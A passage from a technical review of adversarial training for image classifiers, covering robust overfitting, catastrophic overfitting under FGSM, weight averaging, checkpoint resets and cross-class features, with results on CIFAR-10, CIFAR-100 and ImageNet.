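Results on corruptions don't directly apply to attacks, because a corruption doesn't depend on the network's weights. Consider a linear classifier with 3,072 weights of equal size, one for each colour value in a CIFAR-10 image. If random noise moves every value up or down by ε, most of the effects on the output cancel. An attack of the same size makes all the effects add up, and changes the output about 55 times as much as the noise typically does. This is why a standard network can classify 39.2% of corrupted ImageNet images correctly and still fail completely under attack.

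To test the first-epochs view, researchers would freeze the early layers at epoch 10 of an adversarial run, continue adversarial training in the other layers, and measure the final robust accuracy with AutoAttack. If the view is right, this network should be almost as robust as one trained adversarially without freezing, and clearly more robust than one whose early layers were frozen at epoch 10 of a standard run. Runs that freeze the early layers at epoch 0 would show whether those layers need to learn anything at all. The study would also need control runs that freeze the deep layers.

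Even a clear difference wouldn't show whether early layers from the standard run could become robust later, because they stay frozen. To test that, the researchers would also have to unfreeze them and continue adversarial training. If the difference then disappeared, the network would need robust early layers but could acquire them later. Showing that robustness also fades, as Yang and colleagues report for corruptions, would require early layers frozen at epoch 10 of an adversarial run to support higher robust accuracy than those frozen near its end.

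The results of Bakiskan and colleagues suggest roughly how large the differences might be. In their ResNet, whether the frozen early layers had standard or adversarial training made a difference of about 4 points when the frozen layers ended after the first group, and 30 points when they ended after the second. Those layers had trained for the full 80 epochs, so the differences after ten could be much smaller.

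## Whether robustness gained early survives the rest of training

A network that becomes robust in its first epochs can lose that robustness later. This is expected when training returns to clean images, because the loss no longer includes errors on adversarial images. Robustness can also decline while adversarial training continues. The decline is gradual under multi-step attacks such as PGD (robust overfitting), but under single-step attacks such as FGSM, most of the robustness can disappear within a hundred updates (catastrophic overfitting).

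### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, using PGD-10 with a budget of 8/255. The learning rate started at 0.1 and fell tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising. Clean test accuracy rose slightly, from 86.1% at that peak to 86.6% at the end, so someone tracking only training loss and clean accuracy would have missed the decline in robustness.

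The same thing happened on every dataset they tried:

| Dataset and budget | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

For ImageNet, they continued training a network that other researchers had released, and its final accuracy fluctuated widely.

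The first cut in the learning rate produces both the peak in robustness and the decline that follows. Smoother schedules, such as linear or cosine decay, also led to overfitting, and their peaks were lower. But on SVHN, where the learning rate started at 0.01, overfitting began before any cut. This suggests that overfitting starts once the learning rate is low enough for the network to fit the training images closely.

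Rice and colleagues also varied the timing and size of the learning rate cut. With a ResNet-18, cutting the rate at epoch 60 instead of epoch 100 lowered the peak from 53.3% to 52.6%, while cutting it to 0.05 instead of 0.01 lowered the peak to 50.7%. The size of the cut therefore mattered more than the 40 extra epochs at the high learning rate.

### Stopping early and averaging the weights

The simplest remedy is to keep the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy. At the time, the leading alternative to ordinary PGD training was TRADES, which explicitly balances clean accuracy against robustness and had a reported robust accuracy of 56.6%. Rice and colleagues reached 57.7% with ordinary PGD training and early stopping, using the same architecture and a 20-step test attack. When they trained TRADES to the end of a 200-epoch schedule, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. Much of the apparent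 progress from newer methods had come from the choice of when to stop training.

Choosing the best checkpoint on the test set made the result only slightly optimistic. A ResNet-18 checkpoint chosen using 1,000 held-out training images reached 53.1% robust accuracy, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set. Training to the end with weight decay or stronger data augmentation did no better than early stopping. Wider networks were more robust but also overfitted.

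Averaging the weights over time can help further. After each update, the exponential moving average w̄ moves a small step towards the current weights w:

$$\bar w\leftarrow 0.9995\,\bar w+0.0005\,w$$

This average reflects roughly the last 2,000 updates, or about five epochs of CIFAR-10. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared PGD training with and without averaging, choosing the best checkpoint on validation images in both cases. Averaging raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.33% to 50.49% and lowered clean accuracy by three points.

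Fast early gains in robustness do not prevent a later decline. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) compares three optimisers on CIFAR-10, counting an image as robust only if it withstands several kinds of attack. By epochs 10 to 15, networks trained with the Muon optimiser were robust on 40% to 44% of images, compared with 25% to 35% for ordinary stochastic gradient descent, but several of the Muon runs still overfitted later.

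### Cross-class features

In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026), most test images that lose their robustness between the best and last checkpoints are still classified correctly without an attack, but smaller perturbations than before are enough to fool the network. The paper attributes this to the network memorising noise in the training images.

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, offer a different explanation. They distinguish features that belong to one class from features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. They argue that a network learns both kinds early and later stops using many of the shared ones.

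To measure this, they look at the last layer, where the score for class i is a weighted sum of n features g₁(x), …, gₙ(x). The separate terms of that sum form an attribution vector:

$$A_i(x)=\big(g_1(x)W_{i1},\;\dots,\;g_n(x)W_{in}\big)$$

They average this vector over the attacked test images of class i to get Aᵢ. The class attribution similarity, or CAS, adds up the positive cosines between the vectors of different classes:

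$$\mathrm{CAS}=\sum_{i\neq j}\max\!\left(\frac{A_i\cdot A_j}{\|A_i\|\,\|A_j\|},\,0\right)$$

Suppose a network has three features: wheels, a car roof and a cargo bed. If the vector for cars is (2, 1, 0) and the vector for trucks is (2, 0, 1), their cosine is 0.8. If training shifts weight away from the wheels, giving (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2), the cosine falls to 0.2. With ten classes there are 90 ordered pairs, so CAS is at most 90.

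Wei and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. In the main run, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, robust accuracy peaked at epoch 108. The table gives CAS and robust accuracy at three stages of training for different budgets.

| Measure and stage | Budget 8/255 | Budget 12/255 | Budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAS, epoch 10 | 16.7 | 15.6 | 14.4 |
| CAS, best checkpoint | 25.6 | 18.9 | 17.5 |
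| CAS, last checkpoint | 9.0 | 8.7 | 8.4 |
| Robust accuracy, epoch 10 | 36.9% | 29.8% | 23.8% |
| Robust accuracy, best checkpoint | 47.8% | 38.7% | 31.3% |
| Robust accuracy, last checkpoint | 42.5% | 34.1% | 28.1% |

CAS and robust accuracy rise and then fall together. At 2/255, where there is little robust overfitting, CAS barely differed between the best and last checkpoints. It was also similar at both checkpoints when the training labels came from another network that spread some probability over similar classes, a technique that reduces robust overfitting.

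The proposed cause is the training loss. Wheels help a network tell a car from a frog, but they also raise the score for "truck". When the loss is large, using wheels still lowers it overall. Once the network classifies most attacked training images correctly, it can lower the loss further by relying on features that only cars have.

Wei and colleagues support this with a model of three classes. Each class has one feature of its own, and each pair of classes shares one. All the features have mean μ and standard deviation σ where they occur. The classifier gives weight w₁ to the exclusive features and w₂ to the shared ones. A feature that the true class shares with a rival cancels out of the comparison with that rival. Against the closer of the two rivals, the margin under attack is therefore

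$$w_1(x_E-2\varepsilon)+w_2\big(\min(x_C,x_C')-2\varepsilon\big)$$

Here x_E is the exclusive feature, and x_C and x_C′ are the two shared features. The minimum of the two shared features averages μ − σ/√π, so training keeps them only if 2ε is below that value. It keeps the exclusive feature whenever 2ε is below μ. With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, training drops the shared features at a budget ε of about 0.36 and the exclusive feature at 0.5.

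They also prove that a larger w₂, up to w₁, makes the true class more likely to beat any one rival. At a budget of 0.4, raising w₂ from zero to w₁ increases that chance from 66% to 71%. But a correct answer requires beating both rivals, and the chance of that falls from 66% to 57%. The model is therefore a better explanation of why training might discard shared features than of why discarding them would do harm.

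The measurements don't settle the matter either. At 8/255, the last checkpoint has a much lower CAS than the epoch-10 checkpoint but is 5.6 points more robust, so robustness can't depend on shared features alone. Overfitting to the training images might cause both the fall in CAS and the loss of robustness.

### How FGSM training gains robustness and loses it

Catastrophic overfitting has a different cause from robust overfitting. Rice and colleagues point out that a stronger attack reveals catastrophic overfitting even on the training images, whereas robust overfitting appears only on new images.

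FGSM training works while a network is still nearly linear within the budget. As the loss becomes more curved, one long step can jump over the damaging perturbations. *SORA* gives an example of a collapsed network that classifies images accurately after an FGSM step of 6/255 but often fails after a step of 2/255. The network has a low loss at the points its training attack reaches, but PGD finds the vulnerable region between those points and the original images. The training attack then no longer produces useful examples, so training doesn't push the network to become robust again.

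Why the loss becomes so curved is less clear. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, argue that the structure of the data drives it. They tested this by adding an artificial pattern v(y) of strength β to every CIFAR-10 image of class y:

$$\tilde x=x+\beta\,v(y)$$

The pattern, whose strength is β, identifies the class perfectly, but the attacker can cancel it if β is smaller than the attack budget. A ResNet-18 was then trained with FGSM at budgets of 4/255 and 6/255, where training on the original images does not collapse. The network did not use the patterns when β was far below the budget, and the patterns alone were enough for robust classification when β was far above it. When β was close to the budget, robust accuracy dropped to zero.

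A further test, on original images and on images carrying the pattern of the wrong class, showed which features the networks used. With β = 8/255 and a budget of 6/255, a network with standard training relied only on the patterns, while a PGD-trained network also used features of the images themselves. The FGSM-trained network resembled the PGD-trained one until about epoch 8, then collapsed and relied only on the patterns.

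A classifier trained on the network's last hidden layer confirmed that the features themselves had changed. Its accuracy on original images rose during PGD training. During FGSM training, it rose at a similar rate at first but fell after the collapse. The FGSM-trained network had therefore begun to lose useful features it had learned in its first epochs.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also tracked the curvature of the loss with respect to the image. It rose steeply under both kinds of training just before epoch 8. PGD training then contained it, but under FGSM training it ended about 100 times higher. They conjecture that the network needs this curvature to combine the patterns with the natural features. In a control experiment, they removed everything from the images that overlapped with the patterns, so the network no longer had to combine the two, and the curvature stayed low and no run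 collapsed.

These interventions show that changing the data can cause or prevent a collapse. It is less certain that ordinary photographs cause it in the same way. Removing fine detail from CIFAR-10 images raised robust accuracy after FGSM training at 8/255 from 0.0% to 47.0%, close to the 49.7% from PGD training on the same images. Removing the detail made no difference at 16/255.

CAS also falls sharply in a collapse. In an FGSM run, Wei and colleagues measured a CAS of 2.1 after the collapse, compared with 9.0 after ordinary robust overfitting.

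### A collapse within 100 batches

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded the collapse in much finer detail, saving both the current weights and their moving average every 100 batches. Pan trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255 for 100 epochs, and all three runs collapsed between epochs 19 and 21.

The table shows how one network changed between two successive checkpoints. Attack similarity is the cosine between the directions of the training attack and PGD-10.

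| Current weights | Before | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 accuracy | 44% | 11% |
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Attack similarity | 0.82 | 0.00 |

The averaged weights kept a PGD-10 accuracy of 44% to 46% throughout. Measuring this requires recomputing the batch-normalisation averages, because otherwise the averaged network performs no better than guessing.

Pan then checked whether the training loss could have revealed the change. For 12 pairs of checkpoints, half of them from before the collapse, Pan followed the straight line from the averaged to the current weights:

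$$w(\alpha)=\bar w+\alpha\,(w-\bar w)$$

At each point on the line, Pan attacked the training images again and recomputed the training objective, which never varied by more than 7.5%. On the lines drawn after the collapse, PGD-10 accuracy fell by 69% to 77% of its starting value, mostly after α passed 0.6 to 0.8. The collapsed weights did not have a lower training loss, and no barrier separated them from the robust weights.

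Attack similarity gives some warning of the collapse, but only if it is measured often. Measured every 50 batches, it declined from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before robustness fell. Weak test attacks were misleading, since accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% while PGD-10 was defeating the network.

Individual images also lost robustness at different times. About 16% of the initially robust validation images became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median image, and these tended to be the images the network had classified by the smallest margin. Images became vulnerable in a similar order in a separately trained network.

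Pan's weight measurements seem to conflict with those of Lin and colleagues, who found the most distortion in the early layers. In Pan's network, eight convolutional layers in the later half accounted for 58% of the squared change in the weights. But those layers contain far more weights, so small changes to individual weights add up to a large total. Restoring only the most-changed layers raised PGD-10 accuracy from 4.3% to 13.3%, still far below the 40.9% before the collapse, so the damage was not confined to those layers.

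### Why the averaged weights stay robust

Pan argues that the training loss hardly changes along the direction of the collapse, so gradient descent does not reverse the movement. Random noise then pushes the weights further in that direction, and averaging cancels the noise.

The part about averaging is doubtful, because averaging cancels random fluctuations around a fixed point but not a random walk. The average of a random walk over T steps has a third of the variance of its endpoint, and both variances grow in proportion to T. Pan also says that plain FGSM training pushes persistently in one direction, so noise can't fully explain the runs in which the collapse was measured.

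A simpler reason is that the weight average changes slowly. In 100 updates it moves only about 5% of the way to a new set of weights, so it could hardly have collapsed in that time. If the weights stayed where they were after the collapse, the average would take about five to eight epochs to move 60% to 80% of the way to them, the range in which most of the robustness disappears.

In records from Pan and Yao's benchmark, the averaged weights sometimes collapsed later than the run itself and sometimes did not collapse during training. Of 11 CIFAR-10 runs that collapsed, the averaged weights collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later in four and did not collapse within the 100 epochs in the other seven. On CIFAR-100, the averaged weights eventually collapsed in all nine runs for which the records include them.

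### Resetting to the average

These findings suggest replacing the current weights with their average when robustness drops, which takes little compute. Pan checks PGD-10 accuracy on validation images after every epoch and resets the weights if accuracy falls more than 8 points below its best value so far. Resets must be at least three epochs apart, and a run can have no more than five.

The reset works only if the average is still robust, so Pan combined it with a new single-step training method. If z_c and z_a are the network's outputs for a clean image and its attacked version, the loss is

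$$\mathrm{CE}(z_c,y)+\frac{\gamma}{B}\|Z_c-Z_a\|_*+m\,\|z_c-z_a\|_2^2$$

The first term is the cross-entropy on the clean image. The other two penalise differences between the outputs, one across the whole batch of B images and the other for each image. The starred norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Both γ and m grow during training.

Without resets, two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed and ended with AutoAttack accuracies of about 7.5%. With resets enabled, none of the four runs collapsed, and their accuracies averaged 50.45%. But only one of those four runs triggered a reset. Another used a random seed that had collapsed without resets enabled, yet it stayed robust without triggering one, so part of the improvement was luck. Pan notes that no collapses in four runs is compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

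The controls are more convincing evidence for the reset itself. On the seed that needed it, a single reset at epoch 18, with no robustness check, gave 49.99%. Timing was critical. Raising the threshold from 8 points to 10 delayed the first reset by one epoch, when the average was already damaged, and the run ended at 7.94%. The method also fails if validation accuracy stays high while test robustness collapses, as happened in one run without resets.

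Resets did not prevent the collapse in plain FGSM training. The averaged weights also lost their robustness, and the best network reached only 38.34%, about the same as with averaging alone. When Pan removed the limit on resets, the safeguard triggered 68 times in 100 epochs.

### Repairing or preventing a collapse

A collapsed network can also become robust again without having its old weights restored. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a network give a particular answer. In this account, the FGSM perturbation acts as a weak trigger that reveals the correct class.

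In one study, ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 using FGSM with a random starting point and a perturbation budget of 16/255 reached a peak PGD-10 accuracy of 26.01% but ended at zero. When a collapsed network was trained on clean images for one epoch before FGSM training resumed, all three runs stayed stable and ended at 34.35% on average. According to the study, the collapse tends to recur after such repairs, as it did in all three runs when only the first layers were retrained on clean images.

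A penalty on weights much larger than their layer's average, intended to provide lasting protection, gave 36.21% robust accuracy. This fits Lin and colleagues' finding that a few large weights let a network resist FGSM without real robustness. Under AutoAttack, however, the repaired and penalised networks reached only 15% to 16%.

Other methods adjust the attack. *SORA* compares the gradient with respect to the image at two points, the attack's starting point and the attacked image. Getting both gradients from an ordinary training step takes almost no extra computation. In one FGSM run, their similarity began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under PGD diverged. SORA uses the gradients to choose shorter steps when the loss is more curved, and it varies the step randomly from pixel to pixel.

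*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* starts from the observation that networks collapse under ℓ∞ attacks but not under ℓ₂ attacks. FGSM moves every pixel by the same amount, even if only a few have large gradients. The proposed attack measures how many pixels matter using (‖∇‖₁/‖∇‖₂)², where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the image. This value is 1 if a single pixel has all the gradient and equals the number of pixels if they share it equally. When it is low, the attack concentrates the perturbation on the pixels with larger gradients, as an ℓ₂ attack would.

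Results on one dataset don't always carry over to others. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 from Pan and Yao, with Pan's method added under the same protocol. NuAT penalises differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images, and LIET (2025) removes label information during training.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% |
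| NuAT | 50.10% | 14.41% | 10.20% |
| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% |
| Pan's method | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% |
| PGD with averaging | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |

The benchmark keeps the best validation checkpoint, so plain FGSM does not score zero. The best single-step methods match PGD training while taking roughly 40% to 50% of the time. Pan's method never needed a reset in the CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet runs shown here, so its results on those datasets come from the new loss.

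### Consequences for the three views

Features learned in the first epochs can make the final network robust only if they last. Under PGD training, they largely last. Wei and colleagues' network at 8/255 was more robust after 200 epochs than at epoch 10, even though it had overfitted. Under FGSM training, a network can learn useful features and lose them within the first 20 epochs or so, with no visible change in its training loss. Training on adversarial examples in the first epochs is therefore not enough to make the final network robust. These experiments don't show whether it is necessary, because none of them removed the early attacks.

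Zhao and colleagues' repaired networks provide some support for delaying adversarial examples. They had no robustness against PGD when they began their epoch of clean training, yet they ended up more robust than they had been before the collapse, so robustness can evidently be rebuilt in the middle of a run. A delayed start leaves less time for robust overfitting but does not otherwise prevent it, so the network still needs early stopping or weight averaging.

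If strong attacks early in training do harm, a weaker attack could be used at first, but the risk of collapse affects which one to choose. Wang, Ma and colleagues used FGSM for the first 20 epochs before switching to PGD, and Pan's plain FGSM runs collapsed around epoch 20. The network that switched to PGD was robust at the end of training, so either it had not collapsed or PGD repaired the damage. Raising the budget gradually carries less risk of collapse because the loss is closer to linear within a small budget. In Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues' experiments, FGSM training on the original CIFAR-10 images did not collapse at budgets of 4/255 or 6/255.
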